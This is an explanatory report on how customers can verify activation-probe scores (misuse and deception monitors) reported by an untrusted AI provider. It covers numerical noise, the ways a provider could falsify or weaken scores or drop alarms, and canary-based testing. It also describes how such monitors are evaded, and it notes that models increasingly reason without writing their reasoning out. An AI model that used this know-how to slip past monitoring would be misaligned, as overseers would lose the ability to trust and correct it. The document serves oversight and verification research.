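# Verifying probe scores reported by an untrusted AI model provider

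## What a probe score is and who reports it

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers as input and returns a score, such as how likely it is that a user wants help with a cyberattack or that the model is deceiving someone. Most companies that build on the strongest models use them through an API, sending text to another company's servers and getting text back. If the company running the model also sends back a probe score, the customer has to take it on trust, because they can't see the model or its internal numbers and can't tell an invented score from a real one. Verifying a probe score means giving the customer evidence that the agreed probe, running on the agreed model, produced it. Possible checks range from test inputs whose scores the customer already knows to special hardware and cryptographic proofs.

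The provider is the company that runs the model and reports the scores. The deployer is the customer who relies on those scores, so called because it usually builds the model into its own product. An auditor is a third party whom both sides trust to some agreed extent, and who may see more than the deployer does.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on it and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so the activations for a thousand-token conversation contain about 131 million numbers.

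Raw activations are "opaque to a human reader" (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*), but they carry a great deal of information. The same researchers trained a tool that translates activations into text, and its translations revealed details such as a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer them from context.

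A linear probe extracts one such piece of information with about the simplest arithmetic available. It takes the activation h at one chosen layer and computes

s = w·h + b

where w is a vector of the same length as h, and b is a single number. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations and s measures how far h lies along it. To find w and b, a developer runs the model on labeled examples (say, harmful and harmless prompts), saves the activations, and fits the two so that s comes out high on the harmful prompts and low on the others. Many probes then pass s through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s), which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.

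That gives a score for each token, whereas a deployer usually wants one for the whole exchange. Take an invented model whose activations have three numbers instead of thousands, and a probe with w = (2, −1, 2) and b = −1. A prompt of four tokens might go like this:

| Token | Activation h | s = w·h + b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) | −0.8 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.2, 0.6) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) | 2.3 |
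| 4 | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | −0.5 |

The mean of the four token scores is 0.5 and the maximum is 2.3. A rolling mean averages neighboring tokens. With a window of two, it gives 0.1, 1.65 and 0.9, and the highest of these, 1.65, is the probe score. Suppose the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold of 1.6. The maximum and the rolling mean both trigger the alarm, the latter only barely, but the plain mean does not. The model, the activations, w and b are identical in all three cases. An agreement to report "the probe score" therefore means little unless it also specifies the layer, the way of combining tokens and the threshold.

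The choice matters mostly because prompts can be long. A harmful request that takes up 50 of 50,000 tokens barely changes the mean. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes several designs that Google DeepMind tried for this reason. The one they selected slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average inside each window and keeps the largest average. The weights depend on the activations, so this probe is no longer linear, but it still outputs one number to compare with a threshold.

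### What probes do now

The Gemini work is the clearest public example of probes in use. The team trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. If the score passes the threshold, the system can intervene instead of letting the model continue its answer. Because the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds only a little arithmetic, and Kramár and colleagues put its cost at less than a ten-thousandth of what a second language model would cost for the same job. They also tried combining the two methods, using two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than either method alone, though with wide error bars. These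 findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini for its users.

Goodfire, a company that makes interpretability tools, built probes that detect personal data for the Japanese retailer Rakuten's AI agents. It estimates that the probes cost 10 to 500 times less than using a language model as a judge.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is also moving toward monitors that look inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the reason: models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who watch only the text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider those tools reliable enough to be a primary line of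 defense. (They are cousins of probes rather than probes in the narrow sense, since their output is a description and not a score.)

In the Gemini case, one company trains the probe, runs it and acts on the result. As of December 2026, no provider of a closed frontier model appears to return probe scores to its customers. The closest is probably Ember, which Goodfire launched in December 2024. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, describes it as a hosted API that gives users direct access to "features", which are patterns that a second network has learned to pick out of the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Customers can build classifiers from these features. Goodfire's example in the announcement was a small decision tree that used three features of Llama 3.1 8B to judge the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. Both Llama models are open, so a suspicious customer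 could download the weights and run the model without Goodfire, which wouldn't be possible with a closed model.

The sale of probe scores by providers to deployers is therefore still mostly hypothetical, but it is plausible. If models' written reasoning keeps getting less informative, a bank or hospital that deploys a closed model will have good reason to ask for probe scores, which only the provider can produce.

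### Who sees what

When the deployer sends a prompt, the provider may add hidden instructions before running the model. It keeps the activations at the agreed layer, applies the probe to them, combines the token scores into a single score, and returns that score with the model's answer. The deployer sees only its own prompt, the answer and the score, while the provider sees everything. An auditor's access depends on the contract. The auditor might be allowed to run the real model on the provider's premises, or might get only the saved activations for a few hundred requests.

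Providers could make probe scores easier to check by sharing the model's weights or activations, but they have reasons not to. The weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, are the product itself. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying and train away its safeguards. Activations are less sensitive, but they give a competitor thousands of numbers per token to imitate, where the text gives a single word, and they may reveal the provider's hidden instructions.

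Releasing activations with their token scores also reveals the probe. A linear probe on 4,096-number activations has 4,097 unknowns (w and b), and each pair of an activation and its token score gives one linear equation. A customer can solve for the whole probe exactly with 4,097 independent pairs, which takes only a few long conversations to collect. Anyone who knows w and can compute activations can then search for harmful prompts that score low. Keeping the probe secret is therefore partly a safety measure, which makes the secrecy hard to argue against, even though it helps a dishonest provider just as much.

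### Why two honest runs disagree

If the provider did let the deployer rerun the same model and probe on the same prompt, their scores would probably still differ slightly, even if neither cheated.

Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation, so a sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1. In another demonstration, adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero.

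A language model does an enormous number of such sums, and their order changes from one run to the next mainly because of batching. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on how many requests there are. A deployer's result therefore depends on how busy the server was. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which deals with catching the theft of model weights, names batching as the most common source of numerical noise. Another common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines found this to be mostly wrong, since the same multiplication on the same data, repeated a thousand times on one GPU, gave the same bits every time. Later layers pass a small discrepancy along, as *LLM-42* (2026) describes, and eventually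 it can alter the text.

A model can give many different answers to the same prompt, even under greedy decoding, where it always picks the most probable next token and chance should play no part. Thinking Machines asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

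Hardware also makes outputs vary. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), greedy outputs varied across twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits than the usual 16-bit formats, brought the variation close to zero. Providers can also rewrite the software so that batch size no longer affects the order of the sums. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, a slowdown that a provider with a large electricity bill will not accept unless asked.

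These experiments looked at text, and none of them measured a probe score. For a linear probe, however, the effect on the score follows from the formula. If noise moves an activation from h to h + Δh, the score moves by Δs = w·Δh, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|Δs| ≤ ‖w‖·‖Δh‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Taking a mean, a maximum or a rolling mean cannot make things worse: if no token's score moves by more than some amount, neither does the combined score. The bound is also a worst case, reached only when the noise points straight along w. If the noise has no particular direction, the typical change is smaller by a factor of √d, where d is the number of entries in h. For 4,096 entries that is a factor of 64.

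In the invented example, w has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so if the noise on each activation has length at most 0.02, the score can shift by at most 0.06. The rolling mean was 1.65 against a threshold of 1.6, so an honest rerun could give anything between 1.59 and 1.71, and a score below 1.6 would not trigger the alarm. Noise this small could not change the verdict based on the maximum, which was 2.3. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect in text, where a difference in the last bit can change the chosen token when the top two candidates are nearly tied. A deployer should therefore ask for the score itself, because two honest runs can return opposite yes-or-no verdicts, and without the numbers the deployer cannot tell that from a lie.

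The bound helps only while Δh stays small, which isn't always the case. If a probe scores the model's answer and the two runs' answers diverge at token 103, the probe scores different texts from that token on, so a fair comparison has to feed the same recorded tokens through both runs. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few specialized sub-networks, and a tiny numerical change can send it to different ones, after which the activations may differ by much more than rounding error. Honest differences in setup can matter too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that the same open model has performed differently at different providers, which is consistent with differences in how they format prompts or compress the weights. Any check on scores therefore needs a tolerance, the largest gap that will be attributed to noise, and setting it requires measuring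 the noise.

### Hashes and commitments

Several of the checks rely on two cryptographic tools, hashes and commitments. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the standard function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash. A commitment uses a hash to fix a piece of data without revealing it. The provider joins the data to a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes the result. It can later open the commitment by revealing the data and the random number, and anyone can redo the hash to see whether it matches. The commitment is binding, because the provider cannot find other data that fits the published string, and hiding, because outsiders can learn nothing useful about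 the data from the string. Hiding depends on the random number, because a score between 0.00 and 1.00 has only 101 possible values and an outsider could otherwise hash them all and see which one matched.

A provider with a lot of data can hash it in pieces and combine the hashes in a tree, so that it can later reveal the activations for one request and keep the rest hidden. A deployer can't check a score by comparing the hash of the provider's activations with the hash of a rerun, because numerical noise can make two honest runs differ, and a difference of even one bit produces an entirely different hash. The provider has to reveal the committed numbers, and someone has to check that they match the rerun within the tolerance. A commitment only prevents the provider from changing the data later, so the provider can still commit to an invented score.

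## What a provider could misreport, and why one score cannot reveal it

Suppose a bank runs its customer chat on a closed model, and the provider returns one response with a misuse score of 0.12, far below the agreed threshold. The bank will conclude that there is nothing to worry about, which relies on six separate claims, any of which could be false.

| Claim | How it can fail | Why a provider might do it | What the deployer sees |
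|---|---|---|---|
| The agreed model wrote the response | A smaller or compressed model writes it | To save computing costs | A normal answer, perhaps slightly worse |
| The provider computed the score on this exchange | It returns an old score, or scores only part of the text | To hide an incident | A plausible number |
| It used the agreed probe, layer and threshold | It swaps the probe or moves the threshold | To avoid false alarms that cost sales | Fewer alarms |
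| It did the arithmetic correctly | It invents the score, adds noise or rounds coarsely | To make a false score hard to prove | A plausible or less precise number |
| It scored every exchange and passed on every alarm | It drops alarms or leaves some traffic unmonitored | To hide incidents | Nothing |
| The probe still detects its concept | The model or its users have changed since training | To save the cost of retraining | Correct scores that miss real cases |

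All of these can also happen by accident, and the deployer can't tell an accident from fraud by looking at the score.

### The wrong model

Running the model costs far more than running a probe on it, so a provider that wants to save money will cut spending on the model first. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider that advertises Llama 3.1 405B can instead serve the 70B version or a copy with weights compressed to 8 bits. The provider can do this for a random subset of requests, and for fewer when the traffic starts to look like an audit. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving which model answered, notes that users cannot detect such substitutions from the text alone when they are rare. Even frequent compression is hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models' responses from those of their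 compressed copies, using 10,000 training samples per version, and accuracy stayed around 50%, about what guessing would give.

The deployer may not know whose servers generated the answer. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) covers customers who buy through an aggregator, a reseller that routes requests among several providers.

Having to report probe scores makes it harder for a provider to substitute a cheaper model. A developer fits w to one model's activations, and the same w is meaningless on another model's. Activations have 16,384 numbers in the 405B version of Llama but 8,192 in the 70B version, so the agreed probe can't run on the smaller model. The provider would have to train a second probe for the smaller model or make up the scores.

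The provider could also let the cheap model write the response, then run the agreed model over the finished text to collect the activations. It would keep part of the saving, because servers can process all the tokens of a finished text in a single pass, which is more efficient than generating them. The score would be exactly what the agreed model and probe give for that text. This matters little for a probe that looks for harmful prompts, but it defeats the purpose of a deception probe, because the activations come from a model that only read the response, not from the one that wrote it.

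Cai and colleagues also consider a provider that recognizes test prompts, for instance by their similarity to known benchmarks, and sends only those to the genuine model. This is parallel serving, in which the verifier tests a different model from the one users get. The same method would work with probes, since a provider could run the genuine probe only on requests that look like tests.

Requests also reach the wrong servers by mistake. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that began on August 5, 2025 and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window. A load balancing change on August 29 raised that share, which reached 16% two days later. Two other bugs had appeared by then and made the diagnosis harder. The first fixes came in September, four weeks after the first bug began, even though Anthropic had full access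 to its own servers.

### The wrong text

A provider that wants to hide an alarming exchange can attach the score from an earlier, harmless one. *AEX* (2026), a protocol for signing the responses of language model APIs, lists the equivalent attack, in which an attacker attaches an old or unrelated signature to a new response. It also considers middlemen who silently rewrite the request, so that the provider may honestly score a text the deployer never sent.

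Scoring only part of the exchange is harder to object to, because the score is real for the part it covers. In the invented four-token example, the third token scored 2.3 and no other token scored above 1.0. If the provider leaves out the third token, the maximum drops to 1.0 and the alarm, set at 1.6, doesn't go off. In a real exchange, the missing part might be the provider's hidden instructions, or reasoning that the model produced but the provider doesn't show. The deployer can't count the tokens in this hidden text because it never sees them.

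A small programming error can have a similar effect. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) was meant to use activations from the prompt only, but in an early version of its software, the recording code stayed on too long and also captured tokens from the model's output. The researchers could find the bug because they had the code, whereas a deployer would just have received scores for the wrong tokens.

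### The wrong probe or threshold

A provider saves almost nothing by skipping a linear probe, because the main expense comes from the alarms. The provider may pay for a second, larger model to review flagged exchanges, and false alarms annoy customers whose requests were harmless. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its classifiers had cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but with higher costs and more refusals of harmless requests, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026). A provider that is losing customers over refusals has an incentive to raise the alarm threshold a little.

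If the deployer gets only a yes-or-no verdict, it can't see the threshold move. Getting the score and a published threshold τ doesn't solve this, because the provider also controls b. The alarm goes off when

w·h + b > τ

so lowering b by 0.1 has the same effect as raising τ by 0.1. In the four-token example, the rolling mean would fall from 1.65 to 1.55, and the exchange would pass under the published threshold of 1.6. The deployer would notice fewer alarms over time, but it would notice the same thing if fewer people were misusing the model.

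A provider could cheat more precisely by swapping the whole probe. It could take the original training examples, relabel one embarrassing kind of exchange as harmless, and fit a new probe that might agree closely with the old one on everything else. A provider can also use the wrong probe by accident, for example when engineers update the model but keep the old probe, or when a configuration file points to layer 15 instead of layer 16.

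Even if the provider runs the agreed probe correctly, the probe may be too weak or too old to detect what it should. More generally, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) points out that proving a safety filter ran does not show that its result was correct.

### Invented, noisy and rounded scores

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) observe in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a dishonest provider can fake its model's benchmark results. It can fake a probe score just as easily, since the deployer receives only a number.

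The provider can also make a real score less precise. Rounding to the nearest 0.5 turns 1.65 into 1.5, which is below the threshold of 1.6. Every true score between 1.25 and 1.75 also becomes 1.5, so nobody checking the report can detect an error within that range. If the provider instead adds random noise to its scores, it can blame its hardware, argue for a generous tolerance, and then hide larger changes within that tolerance.

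Providers can justify both by pointing out that exact scores help customers work out the probe. Cai and colleagues describe a similar case, in which researchers used a feature of several APIs to reconstruct the full list of probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, and major providers then removed or restricted the feature. This protected the models but also took away information that auditors could have used.

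Hardware differences can explain only some changes in probe verdicts. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often numerical noise changes verdicts when nobody is misreporting, using 768 probes on three open models with different batch sizes and number formats. When two runs processed the same prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. With 32-bit arithmetic and only the batch size varying, none changed in 201,960 evaluations. These were small models and easy tasks (movie reviews and spam), so a large mixture-of-experts model could well be noisier. Still, a provider whose verdicts on identical text change 5% of the time would need to explain why.

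Khatri's experiments also revealed a fault that could disable an alarm without anyone intending it. One model, Gemma-3-4B, produced activations too large for a common 16-bit format, whose maximum is 65,504. At three of the four recorded depths, they became "not a number", a special value for undefined results. A linear probe on such an activation also returns "not a number", and under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, the test of whether that exceeds a threshold is always false, so the alarm can never go off. Here the model's next-token predictions were undefined too, so users would have noticed garbage in the text. If the overflow happened only in a copy of the activations made for the probe, the text would look fine.

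### Missing alarms

An alarm is bad news for the provider as well as the deployer, and companies that disclose bad news tend to get more questions. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents, it received a follow-up letter, published by Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives, with questions about what was covered by the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed and whether the three incidents were the only ones. The questions were reasonable, but a less scrupulous company might conclude that it should not have disclosed the incidents.

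A deployer that receives a score for each request can at least count the scores and notice when one is missing. If the contract only requires the provider to send alarms, the deployer can't detect omissions this way, because a month without alarms could mean that no request warranted one, that the provider dropped the alarms, or that the probe wasn't running.

As of December 2026, no case of a provider falsifying probe scores has been publicly documented. Hardly anyone sells such scores yet, so this is weak evidence of how providers would behave if they did. The closest case involves safety classifiers and was an accident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these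 platforms, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no records in which a reviewer could have spotted the gap.

Anthropic then had one of its models search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. In a February 2026 safety report, Anthropic had rated the risk from its models as very low because it did not know about the gap. It has since corrected that rating to low and concluded that similar problems were now more likely to exist. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic extending its monitoring to most of its previously uncovered internal use of AI agents, and building controls to stop employees from accidentally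 running agents with weaker safeguards.

A deployer relying on those filters would have seen no alarms from these platforms for eleven months and had no reason to complain.

### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) study a similar problem in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*. They ask whether people can trust a company's explanation of an automated decision, such as a refused loan, when they can't see the system that made it. They compare the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin color but gives a different reason. A company might hide the real reason because it is illegal, is a business secret, or would look bad in the press.

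In one of the paper's examples, the club admits people in disguise if they are under 60 and rejects them if they are older. An honest explanation to a disguised 62-year-old would mention age. To hide this, the club deletes the age rule from its list and keeps whatever remains for this guest. The explanation becomes "we do not let in disguised people", which fits everything the guest knows. A disguised 49-year-old gets in and is told that disguises are allowed. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so the guests can detect the lie only by comparing what they were told.

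The general argument splits each input into a part x_l that the company may legitimately use and a part x_d that it may not. Its real classifier C uses both. For any single input, the company looks for a second classifier C′ that ignores x_d and satisfies

C′(x_l) = C(x_l, x_d)

and then explains C′ instead of C. It will always find one, because this is a condition on one input only. With yes-or-no decisions, exactly half of all the classifiers that ignore x_d satisfy it. (Flipping every output of a classifier that agrees with the decision gives one that disagrees, so there are equally many of each.) One decision and its explanation therefore cannot reveal the lie, however carefully the user examines them.

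Several decisions together can reveal that C uses x_d. If it does, there must be two inputs with the same x_l and different decisions, which Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair. No classifier that ignores x_d could have produced both decisions. Testing every possible input would find such a pair, but there are usually far too many inputs to try.

An experiment on the German Credit dataset tested how hard the search is in practice. The dataset describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels them as good or bad credit risks. Thirty small neural networks trained on it had an average accuracy of 77%. For each of 50 customers held out of training, the sensitive features were replaced with those of each of the other 49, which gave 2,450 realistic test profiles. The experiment measured how often these replacements changed the verdict.

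| Features replaced | Verdict changed | Pairs needed, as published | Pairs needed for 99% confidence, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 246 |
| Foreigner status | 2.27% | 301 | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 107 |

If a share p of the pairs is incoherent, a user who tests n random pairs misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. Le Merrer and Trédan say 160 to 2,555 pairs are needed to push this below 1%. Their own rates give 107 to 1,704 pairs, and the published numbers match a stricter limit of 0.1%. The published counts for age and employment also seem to be swapped, since the rarer inconsistency should need more pairs. These differences don't change the conclusion much, because a bank customer won't submit even 107 loan applications.

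The networks in the experiment gave no explanations and weren't built to hide anything, so it measured only how often a liar would leave evidence. The rates also varied a lot between networks. For sex and marital status, the standard deviation was 0.51 percentage points, almost twice the average. Some networks probably almost never changed their verdict, and a user would need many more pairs to catch those. Setting one sensitive feature to a random value changed more verdicts (8.09%), but it creates odd profiles that a provider might recognize as tests.

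*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, adds that a provider can block users who send too many queries, and suggests that users pool their observations. Pooling could work for deployers too, since two banks that send the same prompt to the same model and probe should get nearly the same score.

### What carries over to probe scores

The result about single decisions also holds for linear probes, and the argument is simpler. For any activation h and any score s the provider wants to report, it can pick any weight vector w and set the bias b = s − w·h, and the resulting probe returns exactly s. An auditor who sees the activation and the score but doesn't know the probe in advance has no grounds to dispute the score.

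More scores are unlikely to reveal fraud until the customer has 4,098 of them. A customer could recover an honest probe by solving equations from 4,097 token scores, but a provider could solve the same equations to find a probe that fits 4,097 invented scores. The provider therefore has to commit to w and b before it reports any scores.

Searching for contradictions works less well for probe scores than for explanations. The bouncer must contradict himself somewhere, because he denies using a feature that he does use. A provider that reports a score of 0.12 hasn't denied anything. If it has swapped in a weaker probe, that probe gives the same score for the same text every time, so its scores are consistent with each other however many queries the deployer sends. Sending the same prompt twice would catch a provider that draws its scores at random, but not one that calculates a fake score from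 a hash of the prompt, because that score would be the same both times. To detect fake scores like these, the deployer needs to know what at least some of the scores should be.

People can argue about which explanation of a loan refusal is right, but a probe score has one correct value, give or take numerical noise, once the text, model, layer, probe and method of combining tokens are fixed. Anyone with access to all of these can recompute the score and refute a false one from a single exchange, without needing hundreds of pairs. The deployer cannot do this because it lacks that access.

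A verifier can also check the response itself. Models usually pick each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, and someone who knows the seed can repeat the choices. *DiFR* (2025) uses this to check a provider's outputs. When the provider and verifier used the same seed, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. A provider that had secretly used a different model would struggle to match that rate.

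Recomputing a score still requires the recorded tokens, including any hidden ones, rather than a fresh response. In Khatri's experiments, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed when two runs generated different tokens, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% when the tokens were the same. The provider must therefore have kept the tokens, and nobody can recompute the score of an exchange that it left out of its records.

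## Testing with canary inputs whose correct score is known

A deployer can't recompute the score of an ordinary request, but it can send canary inputs, which are requests whose correct scores it already knows, and check what the provider reports for them. If the provider can't tell canaries from customers' questions, it can't falsify many scores without eventually falsifying a canary's.

The procedure has five steps:

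1. Write test requests that look like the deployer's normal traffic.
2. Obtain a reference score for each one, meaning the score that the agreed model and probe give under trusted conditions. This has to come after the writing, because changing one word can change the score.
3. Send each request once, mixed in with real ones.
4. Compare the reported scores with the reference scores, allowing for the tolerance.
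5. Complain if the number of mismatches exceeds a limit set in advance.

The idea comes from distributed computing. Around 2000, projects such as SETI@home ran large computations on volunteers' idle computers, and some companies paid participants, who could profit by claiming work they hadn't done. Golle and Mironov (2001) proposed defenses against this in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*. In one defense, which suits searches such as finding an encryption key, the supervisor secretly picks a few inputs from each participant's share and computes their outputs. The participant must report every input that produces one of those outputs. Anyone who skips part of the work will probably miss some of the chosen inputs and not get paid.

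Two years later, Szajda, Lawson and Owen, in *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations*, extended the method to other kinds of computation and listed what it requires. The supervisor must know the correct results. Participants must be unable to recognize the planted values, however many tasks they complete, and must not know how many were planted.

Catching a cheater helps only if the cheater then loses something. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* gives formulas for how far checking can limit the share of accepted results that are wrong. Suppose 20% of workers are saboteurs, each worker gets 50 tasks, and the supervisor checks 10% of the results. If the supervisor bans every worker it catches and throws out all their results, at most about 2% of the accepted results are wrong. If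 saboteurs can leave after ten tasks and return under a new name, the limit rises to 20%, which is no better than not checking. A small reseller can return under a new name more easily than a large AI provider can.

### Where the correct scores come from

The best way to get reference scores is a supervised session in which an auditor confirms that the model and probe match the provider's commitment, runs the test requests through them, and records the scores. The provider must not keep a copy of the requests, or it could check each incoming request against them and report honest scores only for the canaries. The auditor therefore needs a machine that it can disconnect and wipe afterwards, or hardware that hides the requests from the provider. The deployer could also send the requests first and get their reference scores later, when the provider can no longer change its reports, but that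 is a spot-check audit rather than a canary test.

Reference scores become useless when the provider updates the model, retrains the probe or edits its hidden instructions, so the deployer needs notice of every such change and a new session afterwards to record new scores. Reference scores work best for probes that score the prompt. If the probe scores the model's answer, which usually varies from run to run, there is no single correct score to record in advance. The deployer can avoid this problem by sending a finished conversation as the prompt, if the provider agrees to score all of it.

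A deployer that buys through a reseller has an easier option if it trusts the model's developer. *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services* (Canim, Kundu and Payne, 2019) describes a customer who sends identical inputs, with the same random seed, to both the developer and the reseller and compares the results. A bank could compare probe scores this way by opening a small account with the developer. The paper also proposes inputs with a hidden pattern that only the genuine model can recognize. These inputs work against a reseller who lacks the model, but not against the company that built it.

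Some checks need no reference score, only two scores with a known relation. The simplest is to send the same request twice, but this misses fake scores computed from a hash of the text. A better check compares a prompt's score with the score of the same prompt plus extra text at the end. In most language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and those before it, so the added text leaves the earlier activations unchanged. If the agreed score is the maximum over all tokens, the longer prompt can't score lower than the shorter one, apart from noise and the few formatting tokens that mark where a prompt ends. The same is true of the highest rolling mean, but not of the plain mean. Scores made from a hash would break this rule in about half of all pairs, so five pairs would reveal the fraud about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). A provider that runs a weaker probe on the real activations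 would still pass every time.

The deployer can also reword a request without changing its meaning and check that the score stays about the same. This test is less strict because even accurately reported scores will change a little, and the deployer can learn how much change is normal only from scores it already trusts.

The deployer can also use labeled examples, such as prompts that experts have judged harmful, but the labels give only a rough idea of what the scores should be. If the agreed probe catches 90% of such prompts and the provider has weakened it so that it catches 80%, the deployer needs roughly 130 of them to tell the two rates apart with a 5% risk of error either way. With a reference score, a single canary can be enough. If the provider has lowered the probe's bias b by 0.1, every score is 0.1 too low, and the deployer will detect this with the first canary if the tolerance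 is smaller than 0.1.

### Open models as a reference

A deployer that can't get reference scores for a closed model might train a similar probe on an open model and expect the two to agree. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) studied how well one model can stand in for another, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. It compared the models' log-odds on yes-or-no questions, where the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. The log-odds equal z·v, where z is the activation at the end of the last layer and v is a fixed direction, so they closely resemble a linear probe score. They can be calculated even for closed models, if the API returns probabilities.

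The median pair of models had a squared correlation (r²) of 0.718 between their log-odds. The two most similar models, both 70B versions of Llama, reached 0.956, and the most similar pair from different families, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, reached 0.852.

An r² of 0.718 leaves 28% of the variance unexplained, so a deployer that predicts one model's score from the other's will typically be off by about half a standard deviation of the scores (√0.282 ≈ 0.53). If the deployer sets a tolerance wide enough to allow for that error, a provider could turn many alarms into passes without anyone noticing.

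Agreement on borderline cases is probably weaker, because much of the measured agreement came from both models identifying the correct answer. The median r² fell to 0.498 when Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer was "true", and to 0.407 when it was "false". Two misuse probes might similarly both rank a malware request as worse than a recipe request, but rank two suspicious requests in different orders.

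The models also reacted differently to small changes in the text. Changes in log-odds from removing a sentence from the prompt had a median r² of 0.451 between models, compared with only 0.168 for removing a single word. Among the open models, the changes in z were similar in size (0.843 for sentences) but not in their alignment with v (0.201).

None of these experiments used a deception or misuse probe, which might transfer better or worse. I would guess that a probe at a middle layer is more likely to transfer worse, since training pushes all models toward the same answers but not the same internal directions.

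Finding out by measuring, as Chlenski and colleagues advise, requires trustworthy scores from the closed model, and a deployer that had those could use them directly as reference scores. An open model is still useful as a warning system. If its scores have tracked the provider's for months and suddenly stop, the deployer has a reason to ask what changed.

### How many canaries it takes

Suppose the provider falsifies a fraction f of all scores at random, and every falsified score differs from the correct one by more than the tolerance. One canary then misses the fraud with probability 1 − f, and k canaries all miss it with probability (1 − f)^k. The probability of detecting it is

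P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

and reaching 95% takes k ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f) canaries. For small f this is close to 3/f.

| Share of scores falsified | Canaries for 95% detection | Canaries for 99% detection | For 95% if the provider recognizes 90% of canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 29,956 |

The last column assumes that the provider answers honestly whenever it recognizes a canary. A canary then reveals the fraud only if the provider fails to recognize it and falsifies its score, which happens with probability 0.1f, so the deployer needs about ten times as many. For a bank that sends 10,000 requests a month, 299 canaries would add only 3% to its traffic, but 2,995 would add 30% and might attract attention.

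The number of canaries sent each day also determines how long a fraud can last. A deployer that sends ten a day needs six days to reach 59. It uses each canary only once, so it needs 3,650 reference scores a year.

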